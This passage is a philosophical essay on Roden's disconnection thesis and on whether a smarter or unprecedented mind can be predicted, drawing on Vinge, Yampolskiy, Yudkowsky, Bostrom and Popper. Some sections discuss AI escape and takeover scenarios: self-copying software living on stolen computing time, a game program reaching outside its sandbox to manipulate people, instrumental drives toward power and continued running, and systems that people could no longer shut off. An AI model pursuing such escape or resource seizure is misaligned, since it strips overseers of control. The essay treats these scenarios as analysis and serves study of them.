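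However, that clause has an odd result. If the independent machines made a spoon and sold it to a family on Earth, the spoon would be posthuman, because it descends from posthumans. Roden's 2018 wording avoids this by requiring the posthuman itself to be acting outside the Wide Human now.

### Functional autonomy

Outdated phones that nobody uses pose a similar problem, since they have stopped contributing to human society because of technical change. Roden therefore restricts disconnection to agents, a condition he develops in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). Discarded phones, ruins and the hulks of old ships don't act, so they aren't posthuman.

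To count as an agent, Roden requires only that a system have functional autonomy, the capacity to use its surroundings to maintain itself while becoming useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees, so arthritis reduces a person's and learning a new skill increases it. Roden also considers a stricter definition, taken from the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, on which real agents are persons, who can answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. He thinks this settles too much in advance, because it guarantees that every posthuman will be a social being rather like us.

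*ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞* (根村, 2023), a Japanese paper on Roden's ethics, sets out Roden's reasoning in more detail. A living system consists of processes that keep one another going, and these are its functions. Whatever a function needs is a value for the system, as sunlight is for a plant. But the nuclear reactions in the sun don't depend on the plant, so they aren't among its functions. A system is functionally autonomous if it acquires functions and secures what they need. None of this requires the system to have thoughts or any idea of itself.

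The condition rules out the phone, but Roden leaves it unclear how much autonomy is enough. In 2018 he asks for "some degree" of autonomy, which bacteria have. As 根村 describes the book, disconnection involves systems with a very high degree of autonomy. Under the lower threshold, an engineered microbe that escaped from a laboratory and thrived in the soil could be the first posthuman. This fits the definition well, but it seems wrong if the concept is meant to identify successors that matter.

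### Three other places to draw the line

The traditional alternative is that humans have an essence, a set of properties that no human can lack, and that a descendant that lacks even one of them isn't human. Roden admits that this view is appealingly simple. It would also help people judge the change. If humans are necessarily moral persons, for example, a successor that couldn't deliberate about what to do would have lost something that many philosophers consider the source of moral status.

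Roden objects that essences seem to play no part in scientific explanations. Natural selection explains how species arise through differences between individual organisms and what happens to those differences over generations. Many philosophers of biology therefore think of a species as a population with a history, which can vary and split, rather than as a fixed type. Roden treats the Wide Human the same way. He claims only that his definition works without essences, not that he has refuted them.

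A defender of essence can reply by drawing on Roden's own 2010 paper. In it he suggests that humans may share a distinctive ability to build thoughts out of sentence-like parts, and that promises, contracts and scientific theories may depend on it. Such a trait would be scientifically useful because it would help explain why human societies differ so much from chimpanzee groups. Newborn babies lack it, so it isn't strictly universal, but the defender could drop that requirement and say that a lineage stops being human when the trait is no longer typical of its members.

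This weaker view handles one case better than Roden's does. Suppose a genetic change allows a few thousand people to tolerate high levels of radiation, and they settle on Mars and become entirely self-sufficient. They still argue, marry and tell jokes as people on Earth do. Technical alteration has allowed them to live apart from the old system, so by Roden's definition they appear to be posthuman. He could answer that they have taken a piece of the Wide Human with them. But then he needs a way to tell a piece of the old system from the start of a new one, and shared human traits are the obvious criterion.

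*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three such capacities, which are staying healthy and active, thinking, and responding emotionally to life and other people. His example is someone who has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever and has invented new forms of art. The definition suits his argument that becoming posthuman could be good for people, but it suits Roden's purpose less well because a successor might be strange without having more of any of these capacities.

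According to Roden, the philosopher Nicholas Agar holds that posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement left some people unable to have children with the rest. Agar takes this test from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who defined species as populations that don't interbreed with others. Roden replies that genetic engineers can already move genes between species, so barriers to interbreeding might matter much less in future. The test also doesn't apply to machines or uploaded minds, which don't reproduce sexually.

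The four definitions disagree even about fairly simple cases:

| Definition | A healthy 170-year-old who lives among ordinary people | Simple machines that mine, build and repair themselves without people | People altered so that they can't have children with others, but who share their society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an essence (for example, reasoned choice) | Human | Not human, but neither is a toaster | Human |
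| Bostrom's capacities | Posthuman | Not posthuman, unless durability counts as health | Not posthuman, unless some capacity is also far above the human range |
| Agar's reproductive isolation | Human, if still able to have children with others | Not covered | Posthuman, if radical enhancement created the barrier |
| Roden's disconnection | Human | Posthuman | Human |

Another weakness of the essence view is that it doesn't exclude toasters. They descend from human technology and have never had a human essence, so the view needs an extra condition to distinguish posthumans from ordinary appliances. Roden's definition already includes such a condition. Of the four ways to draw the line, his is also the only one that captures the worry that machines will stop needing people.

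### Hard cases

Roden variously describes independence from human society as functioning and replicating outside the human network, forming associations that humans cannot join, and having purposes that humans did not set. A machine civilisation on a distant moon could satisfy all three descriptions, but machines closer to human society could satisfy some without satisfying the others.

The Borg, from the television series *Star Trek*, are a collective of people whom implants have turned into networked drones. Each drone has lost its capacity to reflect and act for itself, while the Collective has formidable technology. Roden uses the Borg to show that a posthuman could be powerful without any growth in the individual capacities that Bostrom values. Roden's definition fits the Borg well, provided that the Collective is the posthuman, because a single drone cut off from the rest may have very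 little functional autonomy. In the series the Borg began as aliens, so only a collective that started with humans, or had absorbed some, would descend from the Wide Human.

A population could also separate from human society gradually, over centuries. The people who gave up language for a shared virtual reality might at first think in both ways and still talk to everyone else. Later generations might manage only a few halting sentences, and eventually none. Roden expects that such people would "bud off" as a new species does, because they and ordinary humans could no longer take part in each other's societies. But they might go on buying food and electricity from their neighbours long after the two groups could no longer talk to each other. They would then have left by the test of association while remaining part of the Wide Human by the test of material independence.

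The opposite happens with a firm run by software on a human power grid. Suppose the software owns the accounts, hires the staff and pursues a kind of growth that no shareholder wants. It has purposes that humans did not set, but it still needs people for its power, repairs and chips. Roden says that current AI has not disconnected because of this sort of dependence. The firm also contributes to the system by paying its bills and delivering its goods, so it is a wide human, like the toothbrush.

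That verdict is defensible, but it limits what we can learn about succession from Roden's thesis. A break in dependence and a loss of human influence can each happen without the other, though they often go together in stories about the posthuman. If thousands of such firms set wages, wrote contracts and paid for election campaigns, humans might no longer be the ones shaping the future, even though nothing had disconnected. Conversely, a colony of simple self-repairing machines on a remote asteroid would have disconnected without displacing anyone.

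Software that copies itself is the most difficult case and the least remote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. However, the institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

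Suppose a program did succeed and ran on stolen computing time. It would depend on human power stations but contribute nothing to anyone. Roden's 2013 definition of a wide human requires both dependence and contribution, so taken literally, it would already place the program outside the Wide Human. But he also writes that a disconnected part must be able to function outside the human network, and the program would stop if the power failed. The second requirement is the more sensible one to keep, because without it an ordinary computer worm might count as a small disconnection.

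A virus is similar. It has no metabolism of its own and does nothing until it enters a cell. It can spread through a population and kill many of its hosts, but it can't outlive them all. Self-copying software might be dangerous in the same way, and very hard to remove, while still depending on people. To break fully with human society, it would need to control machines that can generate power and make chips.

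### The denial of a clean break

Critical posthumanists use the same word to criticize humanism, especially its picture of a human being as a unified, rational self that stands apart from animals and machines. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter takes the "post" in "posthumanism" to apply to "humanism". He writes about what comes after a certain idea of the human, and rejects the popular story in which a new kind of being replaces us.

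Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" is one of the founding texts of posthumanism. Haraway uses the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to challenge supposedly fixed oppositions, such as those between human and machine or nature and culture. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles argues that the conception of the human as an autonomous agent who exercises free choice is ending. At best, she writes, it described the small part of humanity with enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves that way. She also holds that technology has shaped humans biologically and socially for as long as the species has existed, so there was never a purely natural human for technology to leave behind.

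Rosi Braidotti gives the posthuman a more political meaning. As Herbrechter explains her position, people may already be posthuman if the humanist tradition never counted them as fully human, and technology has little to do with it. *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, by Braidotti and Fuller, likewise describes a posthuman condition that already exists, in fields as different as health, education and military strategy.

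Much of this is compatible with Roden's view, because criticizing an old idea of the human doesn't contradict a claim about what might exist in 500 years. Roden also shares the critics' starting point, since the Wide Human describes people as entangled with their tools. As 根村 reports, he considers it an exaggeration to say that we are already posthuman, but accepts that we live in a "posthuman condition", in which the character of human life depends on open-ended technical change.

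The conflict is over whether humans' past entanglement with technology implies that there will be no future break. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Roden discusses alongside the critical posthumanists, explicitly argues that it does. Clark holds that people's minds already extend into notebooks, symbols and machines, so more intimate technology would be "one more move in an ancient game". He says that anyone who appreciates this will stop believing in a posthuman future.

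Roden replies that parts that developed together can still separate. Wolves and dogs share a long ancestry, and a species that depends on its environment can still give rise to another that lives elsewhere. If technology helped to form the shared human way of thinking, further technology might undo it. Clark's long record of successful absorption also includes only cases in which people remained a necessary part of the system. No earlier tool could maintain and reproduce itself without people, so the record has little bearing on one that could.

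A better objection from the critics is that the Wide Human has no obvious boundary, so it isn't clear what would count as disconnecting from it. City rats live on human waste, farmland has replaced much of the world's forest, and human activity has changed the climate. If all of this is part of the Wide Human, an independent machine might have to leave the planet to disconnect. In his 2018 paper, Roden accepts that the reasoning he had used to argue for an ever looser idea of agency also threatens the clarity of the disconnection thesis. That reasoning suggests that the Wide Human may be one more way of treating "us" as a fixed thing with a privileged place.

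### Disconnection by degrees

Roden allows that disconnection could be slow and could remain partial. He compares it to the origin of species, in which no mother belongs to one species and her child to another. He also admits that his thesis has no criteria for deciding when a disconnection has occurred. This might seem to support the critics, since a change with no identifiable moment hardly looks like a break.

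The break with human society is a break in dependence. It need not involve a change in rate, since a separation that takes 800 years could proceed at the same unremarkable pace throughout. Nor need it involve a change in kind, because the definition leaves the posthumans' own characteristics open. Whether a break in dependence can be gradual and still count as a break varies with the type of dependence.

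The people who slowly give up language may never cross a threshold. There are many degrees of misunderstanding between fluent conversation and complete silence, and any line drawn among them would be arbitrary. One society would still have become two by the end, just as day and night differ clearly even though dusk has no sharp edges. But "discontinuity" would describe the difference between the beginning and the end, rather than anything that happened along the way.

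Material dependence is different, because a smooth change in the inputs can produce a sharp change in the outcome. If an industry of machines had to build its own replacements without human help, and every 1,000 machines built only 999 good replacements before wearing out, the population would halve about every 693 generations until none were left. If they built 1,001, it would double about as often, for as long as materials lasted. Engineers might raise the number gradually over decades, but the machines would stop needing people somewhere between those two figures.

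Nobody would see the point at which machine industry stopped needing people, because the factories would look the same before and after as long as people kept helping. The share of work done by humans could also be misleading. Machines that did 99.9% of the work would still die out if they needed one part that only people could make, and a single invention that replaced this part could end the dependence at once. To find out how close the industry was to independence, someone would have to identify everything it still needed from people, or stop supplying it and see whether it survived.

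## Whether a smarter mind can be predicted

Roden's definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. Writing fiction gave Vinge a reason to think that nobody could find out beforehand, at least if posthumans were more intelligent than people. Early in his career he tried to write a story about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to a recollection of Vinge's that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI. An author can write a character who merely thinks faster than he does, because he can spend a week on a remark that she makes in a second, but he can't give her an idea that he is unable to have.

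Vinge's event-horizon argument puts forecasters in the same position as science-fiction writers. In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that these writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie behind the wall. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he told *Wired* in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity.

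Vinge had to defend this claim in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans with goldfish facing people. He argued that a goldfish can't understand anything abstract, whereas a creature with human-level understanding can grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he fell back on a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past.

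Hanson's reply is about understanding, but prediction is harder. A student can follow a proof she could never have found once someone shows it to her.

### A proof by contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn Vinge's argument into a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof, which he repeated in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), goes like this:

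1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument works only if line 1 means that the person predicts every decision. Someone who predicts only some of them can copy only those, and needn't be as smart as the machine. The contradiction therefore shows, at most, that each person would get at least one decision wrong, even if only one in a million. Many decisions are easy to predict. When a world chess champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can predict that move with certainty. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, since he writes that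 his result doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

The step from line 2 to line 3 fails even for someone who predicts everything. Suppose a superintelligence published each decision a day in advance and always kept to it. Anyone who could read could predict and copy all its decisions without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could answer that he means prediction by thought alone, without the machine's help, but real forecasters use whatever help they can get.

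People can also use tools. A tester who has a copy of a chess program and a second identical computer can predict the program's next move by entering the current position and seeing what the copy plays, even if the tester is bad at chess. The tester and the copy together are as good at chess as the program, but the proof only covers a person without a copy. The practical limits on this method are more serious than the logical ones. Some computations have no shortcut, so the copy may finish no sooner than the original. The tester also has to give the copy everything the original will encounter, which is easy on a chessboard and close to impossible in a city.

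Predicting a choice also takes less ability than inventing the options. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 and 97 work. Someone who could recognise the best plan on a list could predict that a superintelligence would choose it, even if they couldn't have thought of it themselves. This method fails if the best plan isn't on the list, or if nobody can see why it is the best.

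A forecaster is still limited by her own ideas if she predicts what a machine will do only by working out what would be best to do. She will mispredict the decisions where the machine has found a better option, and those may be the ones that matter most.

Yampolskiy goes much further and concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow even if the proof is sound, because unpredictable choices are dangerous only if some of the available options are dangerous. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have predicted its next move, but every move open to it was harmless.

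### Forecasting the result without the moves

Chess also shows how much people can know about a stronger mind. Players have numerical ratings, and the difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger one's expected score, E:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In chess, the Elo formula calculates a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, each player's expected score is 0.5. A 400-point advantage raises it to about 0.91, and an 800-point advantage to about 0.99. A wider gap makes the result easier to forecast without making the moves easier to forecast. Because the formula uses only ratings, a spectator who barely knows how the pieces move could use it to bet on the result while having no idea what the stronger player will do next.

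Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" to describe how we become less confident about which actions a more intelligent agent will take and more confident about where they will lead. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would predict the best move he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of who will win.

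Arbital makes this more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well hope to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely suggests that your prospects are worse than you thought if Deep Blue makes it, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder.

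This seems paradoxical because the moves determine the result, but nobody can trace every possible line of play from the probabilities of single moves to the end of the game. Knowing that Deep Blue plays to win gives you information that your list of probabilities doesn't contain.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that a pinball's path is just as hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, whereas with Kasparov you also need to know that he is trying to win. A third compared the phenomenon to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it shows that the forecast depends on a known goal and enough power to reach it, not on superior intelligence as such. The thermostat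 forecast fails, for example, on a night that is too cold for the heater.

### When the goal is unknown

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the stronger chess player has taken a bribe to lose. A strong player can lose whenever he likes, so his expected score drops from 0.99 to about 0.69. However strong he is, it can't exceed 0.70, because we can't predict the result with more confidence than we can predict his goal.

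In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is sure they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. If the driver were a kidnapper, knowing the city better would make him less likely to catch his flight.

Observers can try to infer the goal from the agent's record. Arbital suggests that if the consequences of an agent's past actions are easy to summarise, then perhaps the agent was aiming at them and will bring about similar ones again. But a record usually fits more than one goal. A driver who has taken every passenger to the airport may want to help them or may only want the fare, and observers can't tell which from the record until a passenger can't pay. Chess ratings are also limited by the record, since they summarise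 past games, and the first superhuman agent would have no record at that level.

Some forecasts about a smarter mind don't require knowing its ultimate goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. In Arbital's example, people who found superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. The same reasoning works in advance. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of building telescopes would both have a use for energy and materials, and both could do more if they kept running.

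Most goals, especially large ones, would tend to lead a sufficiently intelligent agent to adopt such instrumental goals. Yampolskiy, despite his stress on unpredictability, goes too far in holding that every such agent will converge on them. A machine whose only goal was to shut itself down would have no reason to secure a long-term power supply, and one that had already finished a small task might have little use for more of anything. Nor can we predict from this tendency how a machine would pursue these goals, which is what people would most want to know. A machine that seeks electricity might pay for it or seize the grid.

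### When the rules are open

The rules of chess limit which moves a player can make, and so limit how surprised anyone can be. White has 20 legal opening moves. A forecaster who gives each a 5% chance will be surprised by log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whichever move White makes (one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss). This figure stays the same however intelligent White is, so the opening move doesn't fit Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent.

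Outside the formal game, there is no list of legal moves. The article *real is rich* describes ways to win a chess game in the real world, including switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking, bribing the referees and drugging the opponent. Some of these could put the opponent in hospital, which no move in formal chess can do. The forecast that the stronger side will win may still be right, but it covers much less of what happens. Knowing an agent's goal lets people forecast the parts of the result that the goal specifies, but very little about the rest. For example, a driver who cared only about his passenger catching a flight would get him to the airport, but might run somebody over on the way.

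Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. An agent can be uncontainable in one domain but not in another. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, so they couldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. This rules out one way around Yampolskiy's proof, since a forecaster can't pick the best plan from a list if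 it looks like nonsense.

Surprise alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that a program less capable than a person can be unpredictable if it searches possibilities that people tend to overlook. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things fit this description.

How well people can contain an agent depends on how rich the domain is. *Rich domain* sets two conditions. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and the known workings of the domain must not make it easy to prove that some things can't happen. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, and anyone who has learned the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. Formal chess meets only the first, because people can prove, for example, that even the most intelligent player can't win with only a king left. Human psychology appears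 to meet both, since it is complicated and only partly understood, and people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another.

Even tic-tac-toe is simple only while the player stays inside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that makes its computer's transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The scenario is silly, but people do have to be sure that a machine can affect nothing outside a game before they rely on the game's limits.

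People who doubt strong uncontainability point to well-understood parts of the real world. Chemists know enough to say that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. That limit is real, but it applies only to the method. Physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, so "nobody can turn lead into gold" would have been a bad forecast. The usual counterargument is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, though they were biologically the same as us, so we have little reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of nature. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the laws people now know are about to fail. Chemistry today rests on far more evidence than anything people in the tenth century believed about matter.

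### What people could know during a transition

The exchange Hanson hosted was largely about what remains predictable after superhuman minds arrive. The value of such a forecast to someone living through a transition depends on whether it distinguishes between the futures they have reason to hope for or fear.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument for two weeks on a mailing list. Hal Finney, a software developer, took up the comparison between people and insects, arguing that insects do predict some human behaviour, in the only sense in which they predict anything. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches live very well alongside us. People might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that they could grasp.

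This is a good reply to the claim that a smarter mind is completely unknowable, but it isn't very reassuring. A butterfly's habit of fleeing doesn't protect it from pesticide. Insects also evolved these habits only because countless insects that behaved differently died, and people might get only one chance.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He argued that even if such an AI could do everything the laws of physics allow, people could still study what those laws forbid, such as signals faster than light. Vinge, who had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure its success, conceded that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

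Exclusions like these are among the most reliable forecasts. However intelligent it was, a machine on the Moon would need at least about two and a half seconds to answer a question from Earth, because light takes that long to make the round trip. But human extinction and a golden age are both physically possible, and we can't work out from physics which is more likely. Nielsen's method is therefore more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a particular defence could fail, than for predicting what will happen to humanity.

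Bostrom, who also took part, thought he could predict more. He expected a superintelligence to begin colonising space in a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This applies instrumental convergence, since matter and energy are useful for most large goals. The expansion would matter much less to people on Earth than to an astronomer in another galaxy, because even at half the speed of light the first ships would take over eight years to reach the nearest star, and by then what happens to humans might be settled. The forecast is also the same whether the colonisers leave behind a thriving human population or none.

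Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, if machines can do a job for a dollar an hour, firms competing on cost won't pay a person twenty dollars an hour for the same work, however strange the machines' thoughts are. Someone choosing a career could act on that forecast. However, it assumes that firms, prices and property rights still exist. A single dominant agent could ignore all three, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competitors.

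Bostrom's boldest argument was that the creators' values would determine the outcome. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value. Advanced technology would then let these beings reshape the world to fit their values. A forecaster could therefore try to predict the far future by asking what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible answers. Each value would have its own "attractor", the state of the world that realises it as fully as possible, and the world would probably settle into one of these states.

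If this is right, it could tell people whether the future has a place for them, which none of the other forecasts do. It also turns a question about alien minds into one about human beings, whom we have some experience predicting. But the forecast works only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could prevent this. It also covers only the final outcome, and people alive during the transition would first have to get through whatever preceded it. Even knowing the machine's values might not settle the most important facts. Someone might be certain that a superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible and still not know whether it will keep any humans, because human brains may be an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

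## Whether the unprecedented can be predicted

The debate Hanson hosted was about minds more intelligent than ours, but posthumans might be hard to predict for a simpler reason: nothing like them has existed before. A colony of unintelligent, self-repairing machines would be as new as a superintelligence. Some philosophers have argued that novelty alone makes prediction impossible, though they first made the argument about human history and ordinary inventions.

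### The growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to refute "historicism", his name for the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do it by finding history's laws or trends. Marx was one of his main targets. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, gives the argument in five steps:

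1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

The first step is hard to deny. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates it with antibiotics and Thomas Malthus's failed prediction of mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from a growing population and finite resources, but couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food. McDonough also points out that publishing a forecast adds to what people know. Capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to avoid the revolution he predicted.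 Warnings about a posthuman succession might help prevent one in the same way, or they might attract ambitious people to the field and bring it about sooner.

Popper considers the second step decisive. If knowledge grows, he argues, nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. He also claims to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine could work out what it will discover next year only by doing next year's work first, and by then the result would no longer be a prediction. Popper extends the proof to societies of predictors.

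The proof concerns self-prediction, so it doesn't rule out prediction by a faster outsider. A superintelligence that watched human mathematicians might predict their next theorem, just as a tester with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move. But the superintelligence couldn't foresee all of its own discoveries. If Popper is right, no forecaster can predict all of the far future.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a column from an institute that promotes Austrian economics, objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it now. It doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. The column compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know answers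 they don't know. This is a fair criticism of the claim to logical proof, but not a very damaging one, since the column's author also expects history to depend on things nobody knows today.

The column mentions a more serious difficulty but doesn't pursue it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. People can predict that something will become known without knowing it themselves. The week before an election, for example, anyone can predict that people will soon know who won. So the second step is plausible when applied to the content of a discovery, but much less plausible when applied to whether the discovery will happen.

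Popper applied the third step to historical events only insofar as new knowledge might influence them, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His argument therefore affects forecasts of a succession more if a succession needs more new knowledge. If more chips and today's methods were enough, the argument would have little bearing on whether a succession happens. If a succession needs an idea that nobody has had, nobody can describe that idea now.

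### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

Alasdair MacIntyre sharpened this last point in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the hub and the axle, and in doing so has already invented it. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's general conclusion that the notion of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent", because the forecaster would have to work out the concept in order to predict it.

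MacIntyre had earlier gone much further in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that people and societies don't have, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, took this to mean that there could never be a social science, and rejected it. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the essay but thought unpredictability was a symptom. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because how people understand themselves is part of what those events are. This matters for some routes to the posthuman, because whether people with heavily altered brains still belong to human society will depend partly on whether they and their neighbours think they do, and they might not decide until the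 question arises.

MacIntyre's argument is sound for what it covers, but there are two ways around it. One is to describe an invention by what it does. A Stone Age forecaster could have said that one person would someday move a load that then took ten. That would have been true and useful to anyone planning a large building, but it would have described a canal boat or a crane as well as a cart. The other is to predict something that people can already describe but can't yet make. Ballor notes that Bill Gates did this when he predicted better speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting, because these combined existing concepts. Ballor thinks it is statistically safe to predict that radically new concepts will appear, but not what they will be.

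People have had the concept of a machine that outthinks its makers since at least Good's 1965 paper, so predicting such machines is compatible with MacIntyre's argument, but predicting the new concepts they would invent is not. The argument also implies that any list of possible posthumans may leave out kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

### Roden's argument

Roden uses novelty to argue that disconnections, events in which parts of human society break away from the rest, are unpredictable. He begins by claiming that only a working model or prototype can show for certain that a technology is possible, because a design that breaks no law of physics may still fail.

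Roden's next premise is that a disconnection has many possible causes. He defines it by its effect, so artificial intelligence, synthetic organisms or altered brains could each bring one about, despite having almost nothing else in common. People may therefore learn which technology can cause a disconnection only after they have built it, when one could already be about to start. Roden concludes that a disconnection would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer it from the starting state without letting the process run its course. Its morally important characteristics would then be unpredictable until it happened, and he uses this conclusion to argue that we have an interest in making posthumans.

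Roden's example of an unproven technology, controlled nuclear fusion, supports his case. In December 2022, about ten years later than planned, the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to the target. Until then, physicists had disagreed about whether it ever would. But Roden moves from saying that a prototype is the only *sure* demonstration that a technology is feasible to saying that without one there are no *reliable* grounds for thinking so. People routinely rely on much less than certainty, and engineers had good reasons to expect many machines to work before anyone had built them.

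If a disconnection could have many causes, it is also easier to predict that one will happen, although harder to predict how. Suppose there were ten independent routes to a disconnection, each with a 10% chance of working. Nobody could say confidently which route would succeed, but the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The general point still holds even though the numbers are invented and real routes wouldn't be independent, since many of them need better computers.

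At least one morally important characteristic of a disconnected system can be predicted now, because it follows from the definition. Such a system can keep going without people, so people couldn't stop it simply by refusing to supply it with power or spare parts. Anyone deciding whether to build one would want to know this.

Roden leaves open that posthumans could be understood once they existed, since something nobody could foresee may be quite easy to study afterwards. He suggests that the technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens, such as people who can think both in sentences and in whatever replaced sentences. His view is more modest than Vinge's view that a successor's intelligence is itself the obstacle.

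### A row of black and white cells

The idea of diachronic emergence comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roden connects it with Mark Bedau's "weak emergence". A feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

Cellular automata show how this can happen even in a very simple system. One kind is a row of cells, each black or white. Each cell's colour at the next step depends only on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

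Rule 128 makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so a stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end at every step. We can therefore predict, without working through the steps, that a stretch 3,000 cells wide will be 1,000 cells wide after 1,000 steps.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when either it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when both of the others were white. A single black cell (#) develops like this over four steps:

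```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

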